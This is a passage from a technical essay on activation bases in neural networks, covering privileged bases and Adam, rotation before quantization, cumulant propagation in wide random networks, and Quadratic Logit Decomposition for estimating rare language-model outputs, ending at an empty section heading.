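The variances in real streams are far from equal. Oskin measures their inequality with the participation ratio, the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of coordinates if all directions have the same variance. In the earlier layers of Oskin's ordinary models, it was about 25 out of 768. As a simple model, suppose 25 directions share all the variance equally. Each then has 30.7 times the average variance, but diagonal propagation in a typical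 random basis estimates it at 1.08 times the average. For a neuron that reads one of these directions, with zero mean input and no normalization, the estimated mean after ReLU would be less than a fifth of the true mean.

A basis in which the large variances lie along separate axes would avoid this loss. The loss therefore depends on whether training happens to line up the activations with the axes in which the model's weights are stored.

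### Do trained networks line up with their axes?

In an early test on image classifiers, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017, *Network Dissection*) asked whether single units respond to recognizable concepts because training favors the unit axes, or because almost any direction would respond to such concepts. They examined the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept, such as a lamp, if the overlap between these regions and the regions labelled with that concept exceeded 4% of their combined area.

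They then applied a random rotation to the 256 activations and counted the distinct concepts again. The number fell by 80%, and partial rotations lowered it gradually. The rotated layer contained the same information, since a later layer could undo the rotation. The drop in concepts therefore shows that the concepts lined up with the units, but not that the units are independent. A lamp detector and a bed detector can each match one concept very well and still respond to the same bedrooms.

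Symmetry gives no reason to expect any alignment in the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why it appears anyway. Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. The Anthropic team reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a batch of 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each.

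They also measured kurtosis, which doesn't need a threshold. Kurtosis is the mean fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. They calculated it across the coordinates of each token's vector and averaged over many tokens. The coordinates of a vector pointing in a random direction look like Gaussian samples, so their kurtosis should be close to 3. By contrast, if one of 1,280 coordinates is 20 and the others are evenly split between 1 and −1, the kurtosis is about 73. The model's values were far above 3, and a random rotation of the same activations brought them almost exactly to 3.

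The team then ruled out normalization and rounding errors as causes of the outliers. The outliers remained when the team replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain. Rounding errors could favour some axes, but rotating the trained model changed its loss much less than changing the random seed did.

Two more models were trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks to test the effect of rounding during training. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both reached essentially the same loss as the original, and the kurtosis of both streams was almost exactly 3. In the model with one shared rotation, large values reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks used, but with separate rotations they nearly vanished. The alignment therefore seems to come from many blocks working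 in the same basis, and the model doesn't need it to perform well.

This left Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training. Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient. Adam also divides each coordinate of the step by a running estimate of that coordinate's usual size. For a gradient of (3, 4), Adam's first step is roughly in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient is (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, while plain gradient descent steps along (3, 4) in the original axes in both cases.

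Elhage and colleagues attributed the privileged basis to Adam only tentatively, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination. Caples and Neuhaus also attribute it to Adam in a follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They point out that rotating the parameters before training and reversing the rotation afterward doesn't change the model that plain gradient descent produces, but does change the one that Adam produces.

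Newer optimizers may weaken this effect. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo et al., 2026) shows that several of them, including Muon and SOAP, can be understood as rotating the gradient, applying a rule such as Adam's, and rotating back. These optimizers compute the rotation from the gradient, so rotating the stored axes also rotates the step. If Adam causes the outliers, models trained this way should have fewer. But developers often still use Adam for the token vectors and the final scoring matrix, which both connect directly to the residual stream. Gong and colleagues' own optimizer, ARO, applies one rule to all the weight matrices, and in their tests it trained models 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficiently as AdamW, a common form of Adam.

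The outliers help a diagonal estimator only if the coordinates are largely uncorrelated. Suppose 1,280 uncorrelated coordinates all have mean zero, one has variance 400 and the others have variance 1, and a neuron applies ReLU to the high-variance coordinate. If that coordinate is Gaussian, diagonal propagation in these axes correctly gives the neuron's mean output as 7.98. After a random rotation, it would typically give about 0.55. The kurtosis test can't establish that the coordinates are uncorrelated, because it compares the coordinates of one vector, whereas correlation describes how two coordinates vary together across inputs. If the 20 to 60 outlier coordinates become large on the same tokens, a diagonal estimator in the stored basis still omits important covariances.

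### Alignment without independence

The nonlinearity can also cause alignment, even in a layer before it. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird (2025) trained autoencoders to compress and then reconstruct small CIFAR images. Some used the ordinary elementwise tanh and others the isotropic version, with everything else the same. The main comparison covered five networks of each kind and examined a layer of 18 neurons with no nonlinearity before it.

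With elementwise tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams during training, and many of the beams lay along the axes or halfway between two axes. With isotropic tanh, the activations usually stayed spread out. Bird counted how often an activation vector lay close to a plane spanned by two axes. The count rose from about 2,000 early in training to around 200,000 with elementwise tanh, but remained near 2,000 with isotropic tanh. Similar results with a leaky form of ReLU suggest that the symmetry of the function matters more than its exact shape. The networks were small and had only one task, so the result may not hold for language models.

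Beams along the axes imply that the coordinates are dependent. Suppose a vector is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). This is the pair of independent coin flips from an earlier section, rotated by 45 degrees and scaled down. The vector always lies on an axis, but its coordinates are dependent, and rotating it another 45 degrees makes them independent again.

An estimator that uses the exact distribution of each coordinate and assumes the coordinates are independent would therefore be more accurate in the rotated basis. For the mean of ReLU(x₁ + x₂), it gives 0.375 in the original basis and 0.5, the true value, in the rotated one. Diagonal propagation gives 0.399 in both.

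Recent evidence on transformers suggests that much of the stream's orientation is a matter of chance. Oskin trained 12-layer models of about 125 million parameters and inserted a fixed rotation into the residual stream partway through the network. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same quality. Two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed also used nearly unrelated bases for their intermediate content, even after Oskin aligned the directions they use to produce their final predictions. These results are compatible with the outliers that the Anthropic team found, since training could fix a few large coordinates to the axes and leave the rest to chance.

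In a further experiment, Oskin drew a random basis before training and added a term to the training objective that pushed each of the earlier layers to keep its second-moment matrix diagonal in that basis. An off-diagonal entry of this matrix is the mean of the product of two coordinates, which is their covariance if their means are zero. Training aligned the models with this basis, and their performance on the tests didn't change. Training can thus move a model towards the condition that diagonal propagation assumes, in a basis chosen beforehand. But the coordinates can still be dependent when the matrix is diagonal, as the four-point example shows. Oskin's averages also leave out failed runs, which were common. Only five of nine ordinary training runs produced a usable model.

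### Rotation before quantization

Quantization stores numbers with very few bits to save memory and computation. It approximates each coordinate separately, and researchers have used rotations to reduce its error in large models. It is not an independence estimate, because a quantized model runs on actual inputs and the method does not assume that activations are independent.

With 4 bits, each number can take only 16 values. A simple scheme makes the step one seventh of the largest coordinate and rounds the others to the nearest multiple of the step. For the vector (14, 0.8, −0.6, 0.7), the step is 2, so the last three coordinates all become zero and the squared error is 1.49. Rotating the vector with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign, can give (7.45, 5.95, 7.35, 7.25). The step then shrinks to 1.06 and the squared error to 0.24. The two errors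 can be compared directly because rotating back preserves lengths.

Ashkboos and colleagues applied Hadamard rotations with random signs throughout Llama 2 models. They folded the rotation of the residual stream into the weights and used a fast algorithm to apply the extra rotations inside the blocks. With weights, activations and stored attention vectors all in 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model's perplexity on a standard text collection rose by at most 0.47 points, and the model kept 99% of its accuracy on tasks presented without examples.

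The choice of rotation matters too. According to *DFRot* (2024), Hadamard rotations worked better than random ones in the QuaRot experiments, and a later method, SpinQuant, improved results significantly by training the rotation. Sun and colleagues recently applied Hadamard rotations to image transformers. Their 3-bit version of one small model classified 67.4% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 64.1% for the best earlier method they list and 81.4% for the original model. They also changed the objective used to adjust the quantized weights, so the rotation may account for only part of the gain.

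A rotation that helps quantization can make diagonal propagation less accurate. Quantization works best when the coordinates have similar sizes, while diagonal propagation works best when they are uncorrelated. Suppose four uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates have mean zero, the first has standard deviation 14, and the others have standard deviation 1. After the Hadamard rotation, all four have a variance of 49.75, but every pair has a correlation of 0.98. For a neuron that applies ReLU to the original second coordinate, the true mean output is 0.399. Diagonal propagation gives exactly this value in the original axes, but it gives 2.81 in the rotated axes, about seven times the true value.

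## Cumulant propagation in wide random networks

In a trained language model, the architecture and the training can both favour certain axes. In a network with independent Gaussian weights, only the nonlinearity does, because rotating a Gaussian weight matrix doesn't change its distribution. For such networks, Wu and colleagues worked out how large each statistic of the activations typically is, and therefore which ones an estimator can drop. Their version of cumulant propagation treats the neuron axes differently from other directions at each nonlinearity, but treats all directions alike when it compresses the statistics passed between layers.

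### Cumulants

Cumulants begin with the mean and the covariance and continue to higher orders. Write E for the average over inputs and μᵢ for the mean of the activation Xᵢ. The first three orders are

κ(Xᵢ) = E[Xᵢ] = μᵢ

κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[XᵢXⱼ] − μᵢμⱼ

κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ) = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Xⱼ − μⱼ)(Xₖ − μₖ)]

At every order, the mean of a product is a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups, where each group contributes its cumulant. Three factors have five such divisions:

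E[XᵢXⱼXₖ] = μᵢμⱼμₖ + μᵢκ(Xⱼ, Xₖ) + μⱼκ(Xᵢ, Xₖ) + μₖκ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ)

The presumption of independence keeps only the first term on the right. Treating the activations as jointly Gaussian keeps all but the last, because a Gaussian's cumulants above second order are all zero.

A cumulant is also zero if its variables split into two independent groups. When all the neurons in a layer are independent, the only cumulants that can be nonzero are those that repeat a single neuron, such as κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xᵢ). If Xᵢ is the ReLU of a standard Gaussian, its first four cumulants are 0.399, 0.341, 0.326 and 0.280. The third is positive because the output has a long upper tail and no lower tail.

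The third cumulants of a layer form a tensor, here an n × n × n array of numbers. With 256 neurons it has 16.8 million entries, of which 2.8 million are distinct. A linear layer Z = WX acts on each index of the tensor separately:

κ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zₖ) = Σ Wᵢₗ Wⱼₘ Wₖₚ κ(Xₗ, Xₘ, Xₚ),

where the sum runs over l, m and p. This property, multilinearity, holds at every order and involves no approximation. A compensated change of basis therefore cancels on every index, as it did for the covariance matrix. The price is computation. Multiplying W into one index at a time takes on the order of n⁴ operations for the third cumulants, and nʳ⁺¹ for the cumulants of order r.

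### Hermite expansions

The nonlinearity is harder, because it turns each cumulant into a mixture of cumulants of many orders. Wu and colleagues handle it with Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. When x is a standard Gaussian, the average product of any two different Hermite polynomials is zero. We can therefore expand a function φ as

φ(x) = c₀ + c₁x + (c₂/2)(x² − 1) + (c₃/6)(x³ − 3x) + …

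where cₖ is the mean of φ(x) times the k-th polynomial. For ReLU, the expansion starts 0.399 + 0.5x + 0.199(x² − 1). Stopping at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error under the Gaussian.

Each neuron has its own expansion, because x stands for that neuron's pre-activation after subtracting its mean m and dividing by its standard deviation s. Dividing cₖ by sᵏ gives the k-th derivative of the neuron's mean output, which appeared in the covariance formula of Wright and colleagues as Mᵢ′, Mᵢ″ and so on. That formula covers two neurons with Gaussian inputs. For the third cumulant of three different neurons, the leading terms are

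M₁′M₂′M₃′ κ(Z₁, Z₂, Z₃) + M₁″M₂′M₃′ Cov(Z₁, Z₂) Cov(Z₁, Z₃)

and two more like the last one, in which neuron 2 or neuron 3 takes the second derivative. The terms with two covariances are generally not zero even if Z is exactly Gaussian, so a nonlinearity creates third cumulants where there were none. In a wide random network, a typical covariance between two pre-activations is about 1/√n, so all four terms are about 1/n in size.

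The complete formula is a sum over diagrams. Each diagram gives every output neuron some number of points and joins the points into groups that together connect all the neurons. Each neuron contributes a Hermite coefficient, and each group contributes a cumulant of the pre-activations. A group of one or two points can't lie within a single neuron, because the Hermite coefficients already include each neuron's mean and variance. The sum is finite if φ is a polynomial. Otherwise, Wu and colleagues don't expect it to converge at any fixed width, but they expect the sum of a fixed number of terms to become accurate as the width grows.

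### Repeated neurons

Truncating this series causes a much larger error when the same neuron appears twice. Suppose the pre-activations have mean 0 and variance 1. At width 256, two different neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/16, and the first term of the series misses only 2% of the covariance between their ReLU outputs. The variance of a single output comes from the same series with the correlation set to 1. The first term then gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, which is 27% too low, and widening the network doesn't reduce this error.

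Wu and colleagues therefore calculate what they call power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of distinct neurons, such as κ(Xᵢ², Xⱼ). They treat φ² as an activation function with Hermite coefficients of its own, then recover the ordinary cumulants:

κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ) = E[Xᵢ²] − μᵢ²

κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = κ(Xᵢ², Xⱼ) − 2μᵢ κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

For the ReLU of a standard Gaussian, the first line gives 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341, the exact variance. They still use only the first term for the covariance between different neurons. According to their analysis, the exact formulas of Kuang and Lin would reduce the error by an amount that becomes negligible in wide networks. This fits the contest participant's finding that adding a second term didn't help.

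The correction works only along the neuron axes. There, Xᵢ² is a function of one pre-activation, so its mean is a one-dimensional integral. After a rotation, each coordinate mixes many neurons, and the mean of its square depends on how those neurons vary together.

That doesn't make the final estimate depend on the basis, because the power cumulants only serve to calculate ordinary cumulants, which are equivariant.

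### A tensor before and after rotation

A small example shows how much the neuron axes matter for an estimator that can't store everything. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each with third cumulant c. The third-cumulant tensor has only two non-zero entries, both on the diagonal, where all the indices are equal. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that g₁ = (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and g₂ = (X₂ − X₁)/√2. By multilinearity,

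κ(g₁, g₁, g₁) = κ(g₁, g₂, g₂) = c/√2,

while κ(g₁, g₁, g₂) and κ(g₂, g₂, g₂) are zero. If X₁ and X₂ have equal variances, g₁ and g₂ are uncorrelated, but κ(g₁, g₂, g₂) reveals a dependence between them. Some dependence was inevitable, since only Gaussian variables stay independent under this rotation.

The sum of the squared entries, called the squared norm, is 2c² in both bases. The diagonal entries account for all of it before the rotation and a quarter of it afterward.

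With n independent neurons, the diagonal loses far more. Let R be a random rotation. The i-th diagonal entry of the rotated tensor is c times the sum of the cubes of the entries in row i of R. When we square this sum and average over rotations, the cross terms cancel, because each is as likely to be positive as negative. What remains is c² times n times the mean sixth power of a coordinate of a random unit vector, which is 15/(n(n + 2)(n + 4)). Adding up the n diagonal entries and dividing by the squared norm, nc², gives a share of

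15/((n + 2)(n + 4)),

or about 15/n² for large n. The same method gives the shares of the other entries.

| Entries of the tensor | Neuron basis | After a random rotation | With n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three indices equal | 1 | 15/((n + 2)(n + 4)) | 0.022% |
| Exactly two equal | 0 | 9(n − 1)/((n + 2)(n + 4)) | 3.4% |
| All different | 0 | (n − 1)(n − 2)/((n + 2)(n + 4)) | 96.6% |

The tensor's 256 diagonal entries describe it completely in the neuron basis, but almost none of it in a typical rotated basis. An estimator that keeps all 2.8 million distinct entries loses no information in either basis.

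The next layer's weights scatter the tensor in much the same way. Suppose the 256 neurons are ReLUs of independent standard Gaussians, and the next weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n. Each neuron's skewness, which is its third cumulant divided by the cube of its standard deviation, is 1.64, but the skewness of a weighted sum in the next layer is typically only about 0.025. The sums are therefore close to Gaussian, as the central limit theorem suggests. Applying the nonlinearity again then creates large new entries on the diagonal.

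### One number that rotations preserve

The other correction of Wu and colleagues, the full trace, deals with cumulants of order just above K, the highest order the method tracks. Covariance propagation is the case K = 2. For polynomial activation functions, they prove that the mean square of a pre-activation cumulant of order r is at most on the order of n²⁻ʳ if every neuron in it appears an even number of times, and n¹⁻ʳ otherwise.

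Suppose K = 3 and the target for the squared error is about 1/n³. Fourth cumulants of four different neurons have mean squares of about 1/n³, so the method can drop them. But κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zⱼ) has a mean square of about 1/n², which is too large to ignore. Tracking the whole fourth-order tensor would multiply the cost by about n. Instead, the method keeps only its full trace,

t = Σ κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xⱼ),

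where the sum runs over all i and j.

This one number is enough because the next weights are random. Averaged over weights of variance 2/n, κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zⱼ) equals (2/n)²t for every pair of different neurons. For the 256 independent ReLU outputs, t is 256 × 0.280 = 71.6, so these cumulants average about 0.0044. Fourth cumulants of four different neurons average zero and are typically about 0.0003 in size. The correction applies only when K is odd, since a cumulant of odd order can't include every neuron an even number of times. At K = 1, the trace is the total variance used earlier to make diagonal propagation independent of the axes.

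Rotating the activations doesn't change t, but it makes the diagonal entries of a tensor nearly zero. For example, the covariance matrix with rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) is the sum of the identity, which has the same trace, and a remainder with rows (0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0), which has trace zero. Rotating the remainder by 45 degrees puts 0.8 and −0.8 on its diagonal, so its trace is still zero. Every rotation therefore preserves the split into a multiple of the identity and a traceless remainder, whereas a rotation can mix diagonal and off-diagonal entries.

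Symmetric tensors of higher order similarly divide into several harmonic components. Rotations never mix these components, and no component contains a smaller part that every rotation preserves. Wu and colleagues consider this the right level of detail for activations about to be multiplied by a Gaussian weight matrix, because rotations leave the distribution of the weights unchanged. When K is odd, their basic algorithm keeps only the single-number component of the order K + 1 cumulant, while an augmented version keeps everything except the traceless component. For K = 3, the augmented version keeps one n × n matrix, whose entry for neurons j and k is the sum of κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ) over i.

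At every layer, the full algorithm multiplies the harmonic components by the weight matrix, converts them into entries with and without repeated neurons to apply the nonlinearity, and then converts the result back.

Keeping traces can make the estimate depend on the basis. At even K, the basic version keeps complete tensors, so its estimate stays the same after any invertible linear change of the activations that the next weights undo. At odd K, its estimate stays the same after rotations but generally not after stretching an axis, which changes the trace. The augmented version has this limitation at K = 2 as well, because it adds traces of the third and fourth cumulants to improve accuracy.

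The trace isn't the most accurate choice in the neuron basis either. Wu and colleagues point out that tracking each neuron's variance, instead of only the total, would lower the error at K = 1, but they use the total to stay consistent with their general method. In a wide random network, keeping separate variances would probably reduce the error by a constant factor, because both methods still ignore the covariances between neurons. These covariances typically shift the variance of a weighted sum by order 1/√n, as do unequal variances.

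### The cost compared with sampling

The squared error of an average over N samples is proportional to 1/N, and each run of a fixed-depth network takes on the order of n² operations. Cumulant propagation up to order K has a squared error of order 1/nᴷ. The table compares the computation each method needs, leaving out constants and the dependence on depth.

| Highest order K | Squared error | Basic version | Factorized version | Sampling to the same error |
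|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

The factorized version produces the same estimate with less computation. For K = 3, it stores the third-cumulant tensor as a sum of products of three vectors and collects the vectors in three matrices. Applying the next weight matrix then only requires multiplying it by these three matrices. Unlike the compressed covariance matrix described in an earlier section, this format does not make the estimate depend on the basis, because it represents the tracked tensor exactly.

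Wu and colleagues state their theorems for any target ε² for the mean squared error, averaged over random weights. The basic version reaches the target in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², the factorized version takes only n/ε², a factor of n faster. These gains are smaller than those in the table because K must be a whole number. A target slightly below 1/n² already requires K = 3, where the basic version takes n⁴ operations, about as many as sampling.

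The theorems assume a fixed number of hidden layers, a target that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n, and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe the theorems can be extended to ReLU, but one obstacle is that its Hermite coefficients grow without bound as a neuron's variance approaches zero.

Depth is a more practical limit. The conjecture about mean and covariance propagation extends to higher orders, with an error bound proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, which grows with depth, unlike the error of sampling. Depth also adds more computation when the method is factorized, because each layer adds 6n columns to the three matrices at K = 3. The total number of operations therefore grows with the square of the depth in the factorized version, but only in proportion to depth in the basic one. At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, the factorized version takes about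 1.1 × 10¹⁰ operations at K = 3 and the basic one 5.7 × 10¹⁰, according to the published operation counts.

### The experiments

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using K from 1 to 4 and five random seeds per setting. To get the true means, they ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples. They divided each squared error by the variance of a single run, so that sampling with N runs has an error of exactly 1/N.

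At width 256, the results depended heavily on depth:

- With 2 hidden layers, the factorized versions had about a thousandth of the error of sampling for the same number of operations.
- With 4 hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of about 10 to 100.
- With 8 hidden layers, the factorized versions began to lose to sampling once K reached 4.

Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spaces its inputs more evenly than random ones, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

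The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ in wide networks and grew roughly as Lᴷ in deep ones, consistent with the theory and the conjecture. In narrow networks, tracking higher-order cumulants could make the estimate worse. Extra cumulants help only when the neglected ones are smaller than those tracked, which may not hold in a narrow, deep network. Results for GELU and tanh were similar. The tanh networks needed random biases because without them every mean output is zero by symmetry.

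These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the advantage over sampling held for 2 hidden layers but was generally smaller, and sampling often did better in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a small share of the operations that their code performs inefficiently. They expect a better implementation to fix it, which seems plausible, but they haven't demonstrated it.

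They also tested rare events, using networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers followed by a threshold function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output is a probability. With K = 3, the factorized version took about as many operations as 5,695 sampled runs. Its relative error was under 30% even for probabilities of roughly two in a million, a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695. At such probabilities, sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero and, on average, has a larger error than always guessing zero.

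Two of the baselines help explain this result. One estimated the mean and variance of each threshold's input by sampling and then assumed a Gaussian. The other also estimated the third cumulant by sampling and did better, so the departure from a Gaussian matters in the tail. Cumulant propagation did better than both, apparently because it calculates the third cumulants more accurately than sampling can with that much compute. At probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695, however, no method did much better than guessing zero.

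### Removing the corrections

Wu and colleagues removed the two corrections to check whether they were necessary. Without them, the squared error levelled off at a constant instead of continuing to shrink with width, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

A neuron in the second hidden layer shows why. With standard Gaussian inputs and weights of variance 2/n, the pre-activations in the first hidden layer have a variance of about 2, so their ReLU outputs have a variance of about 0.68. Without power cumulants, the method at K = 2 uses the first term of the series and gets 0.5. It therefore estimates the variance of the next pre-activation as 1 instead of 1.36 and, if that pre-activation has zero mean, the mean output as 0.399 instead of 0.466. Every neuron in the layer has an error of this kind, whatever the width. The output adds up n such errors with random weights of variance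 2/n, so their total doesn't shrink as n grows.

The experiment measures the harm from cutting off a series too early or dropping a statistic, so it isn't evidence about the choice of basis. At K = 1, it removes only the trace, since power cumulants make no difference when the method tracks only means. At even K, it removes only the power cumulants, because the basic version has no trace to remove. In each case, only the complete method is accurate in wide networks, but both the complete and the reduced method apply the nonlinearity along the neuron axes, and a compensated rotation of the activations changes neither estimate.

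Isolating the effect of the basis would require keeping the number of statistics fixed and changing only the axes along which the method selects them. For example, one could compare keeping the n diagonal entries of the third-cumulant tensor in the neuron basis with keeping the n diagonal entries after a random rotation. The earlier calculation suggests that, for a layer of independent neurons, the rotated version would lose nearly all the information.

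### Beyond random Gaussian weights

The guarantees average the squared error over Gaussian weights, so they give little information about a network whose weights line up with particular neurons. Suppose X is the ReLU of a standard Gaussian, and a neuron in the next layer takes only X as input and computes ReLU(X − 2). Its true mean is 0.0085. Covariance propagation uses the exact mean and variance of X, but its Gaussian approximation gives 0.0005, about sixteen times too small. A random row of weights would mix X with hundreds of other activations and reduce the skewness from 1.64 to almost nothing, whereas this row preserves all of it. Such rows are extremely unlikely under Gaussian weights, so they hardly affect the average error, but training can produce them.

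In a first attempt at training with their estimates, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by running gradient descent on the loss that covariance propagation predicted. Both networks had 4 hidden layers. This worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with similar compute per step. They suggest that the estimates may become less accurate as the weights stop being random. Another possible reason is that sampling errors partly cancel over many steps, while the systematic error in a propagated estimate can persist.

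For trained networks, they propose treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part, and they expect that an estimator will need information about the training to find the structured part. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper, explains that particular higher-order deviations from a Gaussian can become much more important in a trained network, so an estimator would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists, among the ingredients still needed, tools for producing this advice and a way to handle real input distributions, which usually have no formula.

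Even small trained models are difficult to estimate mechanistically. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, the researchers would consider it a major breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate matched sampling. AIcrowd's description of the White-Box Estimation Challenge also calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and remarkably hard.

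## Estimating rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) presumed independence in trained language models, but only at the last step of their method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). QLD runs the model on random inputs, then splits each final activation vector into two parts and treats them as independent. The split depends on the covariance of the activations and on the output in question, so it should not depend on the coordinates in which the model stores the activations.

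### The task

The task is to estimate the probability that a language model outputs a target token on inputs drawn from a given distribution. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit. Wu and Hilton chose targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each method about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model. Even a target with probability 10⁻⁵ would appear only 0.66 times on average in that many runs, so naive sampling usually gives an estimate of zero.

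The main alternative is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target output more common and then reweights the results. It works only if it finds inputs that produce that output. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random immediately gives a good estimate of that hash's probability.

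### From n samples to n² combinations

Let v be the activation vector that the model multiplies by its last weight matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get the logits. QLD has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs, record v each time, and calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. Whiten the vectors. This means choosing a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ and setting u = A⁻¹(v − μ), so that the covariance matrix of u is the identity.
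3. Let S be the region of whitened space in which the target has the highest logit. Find the shortest vector in S, and let d be the unit vector in its direction.
4. Split each u into a = (u·d)d, the part along d, and b = u − a, the rest.
5. Add every a to every b, and return the fraction of the n² sums that lie in S.

Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated. QLD also assumes they are independent, which would be exactly true if v were Gaussian. Each b comes whole from one run of the model, so QLD preserves any dependence among b's coordinates, unlike diagonal propagation.

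With 65,536 samples, there are 4.3 billion sums, but QLD can count the sums that produce the target without checking each one. A sum produces the target if the target's logit exceeds every other token's, and each of these comparisons is a linear inequality. For a fixed b, the multiples of d that satisfy all the inequalities form an interval, so QLD can quickly count the a's in that interval using a sorted list.

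In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explains that the method grew out of attempts to fit a Gaussian to the logits. The Gaussian described the tails badly, and most of the benefit came from splitting the vectors in two. ARC tried several directions before choosing d. Under a Gaussian, the shortest vector in S is the most likely activation given that the model outputs the target.

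ARC also wanted both parts to contribute about equally to the outcome, because recombining them doesn't help if only one part matters. In a model with only two tokens, for example, S lies on one side of a flat boundary and d is perpendicular to that boundary. Changing b never moves a vector across the boundary, so QLD returns the fraction of the original samples in which the target was the output, which is the naive estimate. Recombination helps only because a real vocabulary has many other tokens, whose boundaries with the target have different orientations.

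### Whitening and the choice of coordinates

Whitening uses a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ, but A is not unique, since AQ satisfies the same equation for any rotation or reflection Q. The later steps of QLD use only lengths and right angles, which Q preserves. It follows by a short algebraic argument that no invertible linear change of the activations affects the estimate.

Suppose Bv replaces v, and the unembedding matrix changes to compensate. The mean becomes Bμ and the covariance matrix becomes BΣBᵀ. Any matrix A′ with A′A′ᵀ = BΣBᵀ must have the form BAQ, so the new whitened vectors are

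u′ = A′⁻¹(Bv − Bμ) = Qᵀu.

All the whitened vectors rotate together, and S rotates with them because the logits haven't changed. S is convex, so it has only one shortest vector, which also rotates, as do d, a and b. A sum of an a and a b therefore lies in the rotated S exactly when the original sum lay in S, so the fraction of sums that lie in S stays the same.

We can also write the split without whitened coordinates. Let μ + g be the activation in the target's region that minimizes (v − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(v − μ). The part of v − μ that corresponds to a is then

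[(v − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹g / gᵀΣ⁻¹g] g,

and the number in brackets is the same in every linear basis.

Without whitening, the choice of direction would depend on the axes. Suppose the model outputs the target when x + y ≥ 2. The shortest vector in this region is (1, 1). If we double the first coordinate, the condition becomes x/2 + y ≥ 2 and the shortest vector is (0.8, 1.6), or (0.4, 1.6) in the old coordinates. Whitening undoes the doubling before the search.

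The same argument supports Hilton's remark that splitting the logits is more or less equivalent to splitting v, since the logits are a linear function of v. The argument doesn't cover nonlinear changes such as LayerNorm, which the models apply just before the unembedding matrix, and whitening the activations before LayerNorm would generally give a different estimate.

Wu and Hilton whiten with Σ + εI instead of Σ, where ε is a small positive number, and this limits the result. Some adjustment is necessary because LayerNorm confines v to a space with one dimension fewer than it has coordinates, so Σ has no inverse. But a change of basis B turns Σ into BΣBᵀ and leaves εI the same. BΣBᵀ + εI equals B(Σ + εI)Bᵀ only if BBᵀ = I, so the agreement is exact for rotations and reflections but not for stretches.

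For example, take ε = 0.001 and a coordinate with variance 1. Whitening gives it a variance of 1/1.001, or 0.999. If we first shrink the coordinate by a factor of 100 and compensate in the unembedding matrix, its variance is 0.0001, and whitening gives 0.0001/0.0011, or 0.09. The search for the shortest vector then treats this direction very differently. The effect is negligible when all the variances that matter are far above ε. Whitening only the directions in which the activations vary would remove the effect, though it is difficult to decide when a very small variance counts as zero.

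### The experiments

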